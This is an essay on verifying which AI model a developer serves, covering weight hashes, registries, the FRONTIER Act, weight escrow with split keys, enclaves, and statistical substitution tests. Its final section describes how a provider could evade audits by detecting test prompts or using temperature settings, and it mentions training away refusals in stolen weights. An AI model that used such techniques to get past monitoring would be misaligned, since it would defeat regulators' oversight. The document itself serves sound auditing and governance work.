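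Repeating the computation is cruder than either of these methods but probably closer to practical use. An inspector could send questions to the public service from an ordinary customer account and save the answers. Later, at the developer's site, the inspector would load the registered file onto a machine that the regulator trusted, run the same questions with the same instructions and random seed, and check whether the answers matched. This takes about as much computation as answering the questions the first time. Because results differ slightly between machines, the inspector has to allow some tolerance, so the method shares some of the weaknesses of statistical comparison.

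Scher and Thiergart consider a treaty under which inspectors would repeat part of another country's declared computing work in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. They call this "a tall order". It is easier within one country, because a statute can give inspectors the right to enter the developer's building. Scher and Thiergart also note that physical access can often stand in for technology that isn't ready. The right of entry therefore matters more to the fingerprint scheme than the hash, because the hash identifies the correct file, but for now somebody has to check in person whether the developer is running it.

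### Registries and signing standards

In the fullest proposal for a registry of frontier models, McKernon and colleagues want developers to register each qualifying model before deployment and to confirm or update its entry twice a year. Governments would fine developers that failed to comply a percentage of their annual turnover, and companies that used frontier models would have to check that those models were registered. The registry would be as small as possible, with no licensing and no mandatory safety standards. The entries listed in the proposal's summary include neither a fingerprint (hash) of the weights nor a copy of them.

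The omission matters most for the duty on users. If the entry included a hash, a company that hosts the weights itself could check that they were the registered ones.

The proposal would also let developers group models into families and keep detailed entries only for the most capable members. This would reduce paperwork but make identification harder, because a hash registry needs a separate entry for every version in use. McKernon and colleagues describe a closer precedent in the US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical devices, which uses unique identifiers to track particular device models and versions throughout their lives. A combined registry could keep one full description for each family and list the hashes of its versions beneath it. Developers would have to update the hashes at each release, since half-yearly updates would miss many changes.

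The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so that someone who downloads the model can detect tampering. This covers most of the mechanics that a registry would need. But the signature comes from the publisher and shows only that the files are the ones it published, not that a regulator tested them. The public also cannot download a closed model to check it. An official scheme would need the regulator's countersignature and inspectors with access to the files.

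C2PA, an open standard for recording where images and other digital files come from, works in a similar way and is more widely used. Balan and colleagues report that several camera makers and image generators attach its signed records automatically. C2PA ties a record to a file either with a hash, which stops matching if anyone edits the file, or with a looser match, such as an invisible watermark, that survives editing. A hash would also work for model weights. A looser match would be valuable for quantised models, but it would require a reliable way to recognise altered weights.

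### Access without copying in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, shows how a law might give outsiders access to a developer's systems without letting them take anything away. It would send private examiners to audit developers on site, whereas S. 2938 would have developers hand materials to the government. Both bills cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

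A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Each year it would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it was following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor would be entitled to access all the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary. But the developer could require the auditor to work on the premises and could restrict "note-taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials" to protect its trade secrets and cybersecurity, or for reasons of national security or public safety.

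Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would face a second, tougher examination. A verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. The developer could still impose security rules on the organisation, but only reasonable ones narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The organisation would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. This part of the text doesn't mention copying, and a developer that refused to let weights leave the building would have a good argument that its refusal was a narrow way of protecting a trade secret.

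These rules fit the fingerprint position in spirit, but the bill does not require anyone to register a hash or deposit weights. Its registration clause applies to companies, which would file their names, addresses, owners and contact details. Developers would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, partly in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the report need not include a hash. The auditor's access clause could also be an obstacle, because a developer that can forbid note-taking could presumably stop an auditor from leaving with a written copy of a 32-byte root.

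The retention rules have a similar gap, since they don't clearly require anyone to keep the tested weights. Large developers would have to keep each audit report for as long as they had a frontier model in deployment, plus five years. The verification organisations and the developers they examine would have to keep assessment reports, and the materials supporting them, for at least five years. An official might argue that the weights are supporting material, but the phrase more naturally describes working papers. Yet the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the system, could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which may be impossible without the weights. A few lines of text would fix most of this by naming the tested weights in the retention clause, adding their hash to the published report and allowing examiners to record the hash.

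Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension or restriction of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to any model made by modifying the original's weights, including through fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning or merging with another model. A developer could not escape the order by producing a file with a new hash, but the government might still have to prove that a disputed model descended from the original. Registration would settle this for variants the developer had declared. For others, investigators would want the original weights for comparison.

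As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including any requirement to provide access to model weights for an audit or evaluation. A state would probably have been unable to create its own system of hashes and inspections.

Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The cosponsors included Trahan, a Democrat. By September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December as part of a larger package (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

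The bill's prospects changed in the November election, when Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 19 November, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July wording remained the latest complete version of the access rules. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. By then it may also have a rival, since Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an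 AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

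## The case for a neutral escrow agent or divided custody

Supporters of neutral custody want a complete copy of the model to exist outside the developer's control, because a fingerprint cannot restore a model that the developer has deleted. A regulator that stores its own copy can open it at any time, so they also want someone else to decide when the regulator may use it.

Neutral custody could benefit both developers and governments. A developer that would fight a demand to hand its weights to a government department might accept a deposit that the department could open only after a serious accident. In a later dispute, a court would have less reason to suspect tampering if neither side had had access to the copy. A government that wanted a company's model for military use would first have to persuade or compel an outside custodian, who could refuse and force the matter into court. Businesses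 have used neutral custodians for ordinary software since the 1970s, according to Štorha's 2020 master's thesis comparing American and German law, *Software source code escrow agreement and legal obstacles of its execution*.

### How source-code escrow works

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and edit, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. Customers usually receive only the object code, because a rival with the source code could copy the product. Raymond (2007), in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares source code to a recipe and object code to the finished dish. If the chef dies, a customer who has the recipe can find another cook.

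The supplier, the customer and the escrow agent sign one agreement, which sets the release conditions. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from one such agent, lists the usual ones: the supplier becomes insolvent, stops supporting the software, or commits a serious breach of contract and fails to put it right. An agreement may also allow release if the software is sold to a new owner that doesn't maintain the same protection. The customer may normally use the released code only to support its own operations.

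Before releasing the code to a customer, the agent notifies the supplier in writing and gives it time to contest the request, according to *The Ultimate Guide to Software and Source Code Escrow* by Codekeeper, another agent. If the supplier objects, the dispute may go to arbitration. Štorha points out that it may also go to court, because the duties the supplier has allegedly broken are often in a separate licence or maintenance contract. A customer can often keep using the old program during the dispute, but a regulator investigating an accident may not be able to wait. A scheme for model weights would therefore need someone who could rule on a request within days, such as a duty judge.

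Raymond, who once worked for an escrow supplier, also observes that customers like escrow because it gives them leverage in arguments about support, and suppliers resist it for the same reason. A regulator could gain similar leverage by threatening to open a deposit. Narrow release conditions, applied by an outsider, would limit that.

Agents also sell tests of the deposit. Escode's most basic test confirms that the files are readable and free of viruses. In a full build, an engineer compiles the source code into a working program without the supplier's help. Another test assesses whether an outside programmer could maintain the software from the documentation. Escode charges between £1,400 and £1,850 a year for storage and administration, while a single test can cost from £1,500 to more than £15,000.

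Financial regulators encourage these arrangements because a software supplier's failure can leave a bank unable to serve its customers. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* advises American banks that buy software to consider an escrow agreement that would give them the source code if, for example, the supplier became insolvent. In *SS2/21*, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, mentions escrow as a temporary way to keep a service going after a supplier fails. The PRA also expects firms to test their plans for leaving a supplier. According to Escode's *Navigating the New FFIEC Software Escrow Guidance*, American bank examiners now look for yearly confirmation that the deposited code is current.

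These regulators expect banks to arrange the escrow and do not ask for the code themselves. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to deposit their weights with an approved agent, and then inspect the agent. But it would have to be stricter about timing. The British agent NCC gives a software owner 30 days to make its deposit, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A developer could change a model several times in that period, so the agent would need to receive the weights on the day of the evaluation, with an inspector present to confirm the hash.

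### What bankruptcy does to a deposit

Customers want escrow mainly as protection against a supplier's insolvency, which is also when they may find it hardest to get the code. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which forbids anyone to take the bankrupt company's property. If the deposited code still belongs to the supplier, the customer can't collect it, and the agent may have to give it back. The Bankruptcy Code also invalidates clauses that take effect simply because a company files for bankruptcy. Raymond quotes lawyers in the 1980s who advised customers to avoid this by making release depend on something else, such as the supplier's failure to maintain the software.

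The customer could lose its licence too. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence it had granted, which left the licensee with only a claim for money against a company that had little. Congress changed the law in 1988 by adding *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code*, which lets the licensee treat the licence as ended or keep its rights. Lawyers try to bring escrow under the same protection. Eric Goldman's *Drafting Exercises* include a clause in which the supplier acknowledges that the escrow agreement is "supplementary to" the licence, the phrase used in Section 365(n).

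Štorha still concludes that escrow is not a viable protection for customers against a supplier's bankruptcy. The supplier normally keeps ownership of the deposit and can refuse to release it, and the official managing the bankruptcy may sell the software regardless of the customer's rights. Štorha bases this conclusion on statutes and standard contracts rather than a count of cases, and it concerns customers who had only a contract to rely on.

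A regulator might be worse off than a customer, because Section 365(n) protects licensees and a regulator would not usually have a licence. The weights would probably qualify as intellectual property, since the definition the U.S. Congress enacted in 1988 includes trade secrets. A deposit law could avoid much of the difficulty by making the custodian the owner of the deposited drives while the developer kept its rights in the model. It could also make release depend on events unrelated to insolvency, such as an accident or suspected model substitution.

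### How often deposits are complete, and how often anyone opens them

The figures on incomplete deposits come from the companies that sell the tests. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed further input from programmers. Escode's *Enterprise Escrow Best Practices Report* says that more than 76% of deposits sent to Iron Mountain for analysis were incomplete. Iron Mountain's *Product Profile* cites unnamed "studies" for a range of 80 to 90%. Iron Mountain had an interest in high numbers, and customers who paid for an analysis may already have suspected a problem. None of these percentages is reliable, though it is plausible that many deposits are incomplete, because a supplier gains little from preparing one carefully.

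There is even less evidence on releases. In the same Iron Mountain announcement, 62% of 174 technology and business leaders said their companies always or sometimes included escrow in software agreements. Few of those deposits may ever be opened. In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich (2001), a practising lawyer, gives the infrequency of releases as one reason escrow may be unnecessary. Escode's *The Case for Technology Escrow* offers individual cases, such as a publishing company whose software developer ran out of money, but success stories from an agent can't establish a rate.

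A regulator wouldn't necessarily mind if releases were rare, since it would hope never to need most of its deposits. The possibility that many deposits are unusable is more worrying, because the fault may stay hidden until after an accident.

### How weights differ from source code

A deposit of weights is easier to check than a deposit of source code. The custodian can compare the file's hash with the one the inspector recorded at the evaluation, load the weights, and repeat some of the evaluation questions. If the answers match, the deposit works. The custodian needs the serving software and settings to do this, but it doesn't need to understand how the developer trained the model, whereas a customer that receives source code has to maintain it.

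For the same reason, stolen weights are more dangerous than stolen source code. A thief may need the original programmers to make much use of source code, and the main victim is the supplier. Anyone with suitable hardware and serving software can run stolen weights. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from a British defence think tank, notes that anyone who downloads openly released weights can run, retrain or inspect the model. A thief could do the same with a stolen copy, and could train away its refusals. The victims might then be members of the public with no contract with the agent or the developer.

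Commercial agents may not be ready for that responsibility. Mezrich criticised the confidentiality, liability and indemnity terms that agents offered in 2001, and Escode's guide still lists a limit on the agent's liability among the standard terms. Such a limit may be reasonable for a payroll program, but capped compensation would be of little use to a developer whose most valuable asset had been stolen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. A private agent that relied on this help would be less independent of the government.

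Commercial escrow was also not designed to prove which version of a program a supplier is running. Escode says automatic daily copying keeps a deposit in line with the live product, but the copies come from the supplier's own files, and the supplier could run something else. Customers seldom need to worry about this, because they want a working program and would notice if the live one behaved badly. A regulator that suspects model substitution would have to compare the served model with the deposit, no matter who holds the deposit.

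Some agents now sell "AI escrow". According to Escode's guide, such a deposit includes the model's weights, its training settings and descriptions of its training data. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* starts at $599 a month, plus a $499 setup fee. For $1,019 a month, the company also rebuilds the customer's system up to four times a year to show that the deposit works. Its sales page cites Builder.ai, once valued at $1.5 billion, which became insolvent in 2025 and left customers to work out how to keep their apps running.

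These services protect businesses that build products on top of AI models. Codekeeper lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the platforms it covers, but says a customer cannot deposit the weights of a model it uses through a provider. The customer can deposit its own prompts, workflows and settings, and any fine-tuned versions it owns. Only the frontier developer could deposit the underlying model, and a customer's escrow contract does not oblige it to. Statutes that require makers of voting machines to deposit their software are a closer precedent in that respect.

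A law could compel the deposit, but the two sides would still need to agree on a custodian. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that a third party acceptable to both sides is hard to find and often costs too much. It proposes using zero-knowledge proofs instead, though these remain slow for large models. Another option is to divide control among several custodians, so that nobody has to trust any one of them completely.

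### Splitting the key

On the day of the evaluation, the inspector's machine encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit key. The encrypted file is as large as the original but useless without the key. The machine then splits the key into five shares, gives each share to a different holder, and erases the key. Any three holders can later rebuild the key.

The usual method is named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. It works because three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. The secret is the height at which the parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one other point on the curve.

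A small example shows how this works. Let the secret be 6, and keep only the remainder after dividing every result by 17. The machine chooses two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and calculates

f(x) = 6 + 4x + 2x².

The five holders receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 5, f(3) = 2, f(4) = 3 and f(5) = 8. If the first three holders cooperate, they can recover the secret with

f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 15 + 2 = 23,

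which leaves a remainder of 6. If only the first two cooperate, they learn nothing. Every secret from 0 to 16 is consistent with their shares, because for each one there is a third share that would produce it. A real system does the same arithmetic with a prime number of more than 256 bits in place of 17.

The holders might be the regulator, the developer, a private escrow agent, a court and a university. The regulator and the developer together would still need a third holder to open the copy, and neither could stop the other three from opening it together.

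To see how much safety this adds, assume that each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing control of its share to a thief, and that these chances are independent. The probability that a thief obtains at least three of the five shares in a year is

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.0000776,

or about 0.008%. A single holder of the whole key would have a 2% chance of losing it, which is roughly 260 times as high. The thief would also have to steal the encrypted file.

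Requiring more holders to cooperate makes theft harder but permanent loss of the copy more likely. The table assumes that each holder also has an independent 2% chance per year of accidentally destroying its share.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a thief can rebuild the key | Yearly chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Any three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |
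| All five of five | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |

If all five holders had to cooperate, theft would be almost impossible, but one careless or uncooperative holder could make the copy useless. A developer that held a share could withhold it to block an investigation. Requiring any three of the five holders is a reasonable compromise.

The yearly figure understates the risk if a thief can collect shares over several years. A holder with a 2% yearly risk has about an 18% chance of losing its share over ten years. If stolen shares stay valid, the chance that a thief eventually has three of them is about 4.6%, compared with 0.08% if the thief had to steal all three within the same year. The holders can prevent this buildup by replacing their shares every year. They jointly create a new parabola that crosses the axis at the same height, then erase the old points. The key stays the same, but an old share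 no longer works with new ones. This keeps the ten-year risk near 0.08%, provided that the holders do erase their old shares.

### Why the holders may fail together

The assumption that the risks are independent matters more than the exact 2% figure. Five holders may buy the same security hardware, store their shares with the same cloud company, or hire the same contractor. One flaw could then expose several shares. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the model would also attack all five holders, and would get better at it with practice.

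Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a single event that exposes at least three shares. The total risk then rises from 0.008% to about 0.108%, and almost all of it comes from that event. Adding a sixth or seventh holder would hardly help. Giving the existing holders separate equipment, suppliers and staff would help more.

The same applies to political pressure. If three of the holders are government bodies, the government can open the copy without asking anyone else. Two agencies of one government, as in the American plan of the 1990s for escrow of encryption keys, share the work but still serve the same government. Private holders are only a partial answer, because a government may be able to order them to cooperate. An agent that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to please the developer, so it would be safer to fund agents through a levy on all developers and have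 the regulator assign them.

### When somebody has to run the copy

Splitting the key protects a copy in storage, but to test the model, the holders have to decrypt the weights and load them onto AI chips. While the weights are decrypted, security depends on one building and the people inside it.

If the testing site has the same 2% yearly risk of theft as a single holder, spread evenly over the year, then two weeks of testing carry a risk of

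2% × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.077%,

which is about ten times the yearly risk from the divided key. A thief who knew the schedule would wait for those two weeks, so the true ratio may be higher. Frequent use makes it worse. A custodian that ran the model continuously to compare it with the public service would lose nearly all the benefit of splitting the key.

If three holders rebuild the key from their shares on one machine, anyone who copies it can later open any stored copy of the encrypted file. Some cryptographic protocols avoid this by letting each holder use its share separately, so the complete key never exists in one place. These protocols don't protect the weights once they are decrypted.

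Holders can also limit what leaves the testing site. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) describes such a system for an AI model that allocates orders in a market. The operator stores the encrypted weights, and a committee holds the decryption keys through a threshold scheme like the one above. When somebody challenges one of the model's decisions, the committee runs the model again on the same input and jointly signs a statement of whether the result matches. The challenger gets the verdict without seeing the weights. The paper acknowledges that everyone has to trust the committee. A regulator could use the same procedure by sending its test questions to the holders and receiving only the answers. However, it could not then study the model's internal workings or retrain it to remove its refusals.

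The protected part of a chip that attestation relies on, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, could reduce the trust that the committee needs. The enclave decrypts the weights internally, so the people who operate the machine cannot read them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) sets out a procedure for checking a proprietary model in this way, including its fine-tuning, one block of layers at a time. The enclave loads the block's parameters and compares their hashes with those recorded earlier. It then repeats the block's calculation and rejects the result if

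‖recomputed output − recorded output‖ ÷ ‖recorded output‖ > τ,

where τ is a small tolerance for differences between machines. Because the enclave handles one block at a time, it never has to hold the entire model.

Reuel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how secure methods such as enclaves were against auditors who tried to take the weights out. Unlike a hacker on the internet, an auditor who controls the building can take their time attacking the hardware itself. Enclaves are therefore better as an addition to guards and locked doors than as a replacement.

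### Sealed copies and shared facilities

The encrypted file can stay at the developer's site. An inspector could write it to a set of drives, record its hash, and lock the drives in a safe with numbered seals that break if anyone opens the door. The five holders would keep their shares of the key elsewhere. The developer already has the weights, so the safe doesn't add another site for thieves to target, and even someone who stole three shares would have to break into the developer's building to get the file.

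The developer could still destroy the sealed drives, but it couldn't do so unnoticed or claim that routine cleaning had deleted the file. It also couldn't substitute another model, because the hash wouldn't match. The sealed copy is therefore stronger evidence than a file the developer merely promises to keep. It is weaker than a copy stored elsewhere, since a fire or a desperate developer could destroy both the original and the safe. A second encrypted copy in an agent's vault would remove most of that weakness. It would give thieves another target, but the vault would contain no part of the decryption key.

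For testing, regulators and developers could share a facility that neither could enter alone. The developer would bring the model, the regulator would bring its tests, and both would inspect the machines before use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that enclaves in such a setting could run only code both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's secrets, including the regulator's test questions. They list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that have to start early. A facility within one country should be easier to set up than one shared by rival states.

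A commercial version of shared control may already exist. *Escrow VPC for LLM serving*, a sysdesign-wiki entry based on a May 2026 Slack engineering post, reports that Slack has run an outside provider's models in an "escrow" virtual private cloud, a closed-off section of a cloud company's data centre. The customer controls this section but cannot read the provider's weights, and the provider cannot read the customer's data. This account is second-hand and relies on Slack's own description, and the arrangement exists to serve users, not to preserve evidence. If it works as described, though, a developer has been willing to place proprietary weights in an environment that another company controls. A regulator might ask for similar terms, but it would also have to trust the cloud company, which owns the machines and may have a stake in the developer.

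## Can a stored copy show which model is being served?

To check the public service against a stored copy, a custodian sends both the same prompts and compares the results.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Because of this randomness, two identical copies will usually answer the same prompt in different words, so the custodian needs statistics to tell whether the differences are due to chance or to a different model being served.

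### Comparing sampled text

The simplest tests need only text, which anyone with a customer account can collect. An early example comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the reference weights and several from the service, then counts how many positions in each pair of answers have the same token. The test calculates

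D = (average matches within the stored answers) + (average matches within the served answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets).

Suppose two 50-token answers from the stored model match in 12 places on average, and so do two answers from the service. If the models are the same, a stored answer and a served answer should also match in about 12 places, so D, the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match in only 9 places, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To learn how large D can get by chance, the tester draws two sets of answers from the stored model, calculates D between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. A service fails if its D exceeds 95% of these values, so a service running the stored model would fail about one test in 20.

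In simulations, Gao and her co-authors gave five open-weight models 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and compared the original weights with quantised or watermarked versions. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It detected fine-tuning of a Llama model more than half the time, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It distinguished models from different families every time, but detected some swaps between Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

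They then audited 31 commercial endpoints (each a single model offered by one company) in the summer of 2024, comparing them with Meta's published Llama weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. That doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers were also less varied than the original's, which a different sampling setting could have caused. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose audited endpoints all passed.

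Text comparison works less well when the substitution is subtle or partial. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on models quantised to 8 bits. For smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, the rate at which it would wrongly flag a service running the original model. For larger models, the detection rate fell to about 5% when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version. These results are much worse than the 2024 simulations suggested. Cai and colleagues estimated chance variation by shuffling the two sets of answers together, a shortcut that Gao and colleagues had warned could make the test less sensitive, but this may not explain the whole gap.

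Other text-based methods were no better at detecting quantisation. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 answers per model version, but the classifiers were right only about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and usually not even that if the model had a hidden instruction to claim another name.

The custodian can get more out of the same text by using the stored weights to score it. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, feed each served answer through the reference model and measure how surprising the model finds it. The surprise of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. For a whole answer, they calculate

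z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

An honest service with an unusual temperature shifts z for every answer, so the method first finds the temperature that brings the scores as close as possible to zero overall. An answer from another model tends to stay surprising after this adjustment. The method then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a limit, which was between five and eight answers out of 200 in the main experiments.

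Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies tested 26 honest endpoints serving two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. With 200 requests per audit, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest services by replacing 10% of the answers with real answers from other models. The method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. An adapted Gao test, calibrated on the same range of honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried it on.

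The method did worst in the case that matters most to a regulator, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The detection rate for long answers never exceeded 7% in that case, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. When another company served the same previous release, the method detected it 69% of the time with only 10% of the answers replaced. The test's result can therefore depend as much on how a company serves a model as on which model it serves.

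### Probabilities and shared random seeds

Some APIs report the probabilities behind each token as well as the text. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a data trust that relies on comparing these probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest test that uses software alone, and say it can expose quantisation or a minor version change. But they give sample answers, not a measured detection rate, and conclude that the test is still not accurate enough. Even with the same weights, the probabilities varied with the serving software and between two types of NVIDIA chip.

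APIs also limit access to token probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API could return them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. A law could make developers provide these probabilities to the regulator, but a special channel for regulators would show the developer which requests were tests. Requiring developers to provide the same data to every API customer would be safer.

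*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes most of the randomness. It relies on the way common serving software picks a token, which is to add a random number generated from a seed to the model's score for each token and choose the highest total. If the model scores "river" at 5.0 and "stream" at 4.6, and the seed adds 0.3 and 1.1, the totals are 5.3 and 5.7, so the software picks "stream". A custodian with the same weights, seed and settings should get the same token. If the service returned "river" instead, the gap between the two totals is 0.4. Rounding differences between machines can reverse a near tie, but a different model produces more and larger gaps.

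Tests of the method on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion parameters used up to about a million tokens for each configuration. With the correct weights, more than 98% of tokens matched. The method separated a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, roughly a page of text. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the provider adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its average surprise looked normal, a simpler comparison of probabilities failed, but this method still worked.

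Karvonen and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot use the method on closed models because they lack the weights. A custodian with a reference copy would have the weights, but would still need the developer to disclose the seeds and sampling procedure. The method is also untested on services that speed up their answers by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check.

| Test | Needed from the service | Needed from the reference model | Main weakness |
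|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens (Gao and colleagues) | Several text answers per prompt | Sampled answers, which can be old recordings | Misses partial and subtle substitution |
| Surprise scores (Mei and colleagues) | One text answer per prompt | Weights | Can miss a close relative of the approved model |
| Output probabilities (Cai and colleagues) | Text and token probabilities | Weights | Many APIs withhold the probabilities |
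| Replay (Karvonen and colleagues) | Text, random seed and sampling settings | Weights and matching software | Needs the developer's cooperation |

### Honest reasons for a mismatch

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it was run 1,000 times on one prompt with random sampling switched off. Software that fixes the order of the calculations can remove much of this variation, but only if the custodian has the same type of chip and serving software as the developer.

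The regulator also has to decide which differences to tolerate. Mei and colleagues count some quantised versions as honest, whereas Karvonen and colleagues treat 4-bit quantisation as a violation when the provider has promised 16 bits. Disputes can arise even when the weights are unquantised. In one of the replay experiments, running the correct weights on a different software package produced deviations about as large as those from 8-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main honest baseline. A regulator that did the same would have to explain to a developer using that package why the developer had failed.

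Instructions that a company adds to conversations can cause an audit to flag the correct model. One company in the API-TAIL experiments openly added its own instructions to every conversation, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Sampling settings can also cause false alarms. When Mei and colleagues left settings that discourage repetition out of their list of honest configurations, the false-alarm rate for one developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

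In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues ran a replay test on five companies that served the same small Llama model. They set the temperature to zero, which removes randomness in choosing each word and so the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three deviated more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older conversation format with an older hidden prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. The researchers were right not to call the difference evidence of a worse model.

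Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, add a further difficulty. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit method that flagged 78% of complete model substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of cases in which the same model had switched between low and high reasoning effort. Developers may also hide the intermediate steps, and unless the custodian has them, the stored model cannot correctly score the answer that followed. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) works from summaries of the reasoning because outside auditors usually see only a fixed user interface.

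A safety filter creates a similar problem. If a separate program blocks an answer and returns a standard refusal, the stored model may assign that refusal a very low probability. The custodian cannot tell from the refusal whether the developer has added a filter or retrained the model. Excluding every prompt that triggers a refusal would avoid false alarms, but it would also exclude the dangerous requests that the regulator cares about most.

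Routing requests between models looks just like partial substitution. If a service sends easy questions to a small approved model and hard ones to a large approved model, a custodian needs copies of both and a record of which one answered. A sensitive test will also correctly detect a difference after every declared update, so the custodian needs the new version before the developer releases it.

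Tests that identify a model can be too coarse to detect updates. Ristea and Mavroudis describe one that distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy using eight queries. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that the designers of a similar set of queries deliberately made them insensitive to small changes. Such a test can confirm that a service is still running a certain model without ruling out that someone has retrained it.

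Frequent testing multiplies the false alarms. If an honest service has a 5% chance of failing each weekly test, and the tests are independent, its chance of failing at least once in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

If the custodian requires a second failure on fresh prompts before acting, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to about 12%. Retesting won't help if a hidden prompt or an unfamiliar chip caused the first failure, because the same cause will make the second test fail too. A failed comparison is therefore a good reason to inspect the developer's servers, but it is too weak as evidence to justify a fine.

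### A developer that expects to be tested

A dishonest developer could serve the approved model only when it suspects a test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known benchmark questions and sends any match to the genuine model, which makes fixed lists of test questions unreliable. Fresh prompts that resemble ordinary requests and come from ordinary accounts are harder to recognise. Mei and colleagues already use real user conversations, along with coding and maths problems. Tests at temperature zero are easier to evade, because a provider can run the approved model at that setting and a cheaper one at all others.

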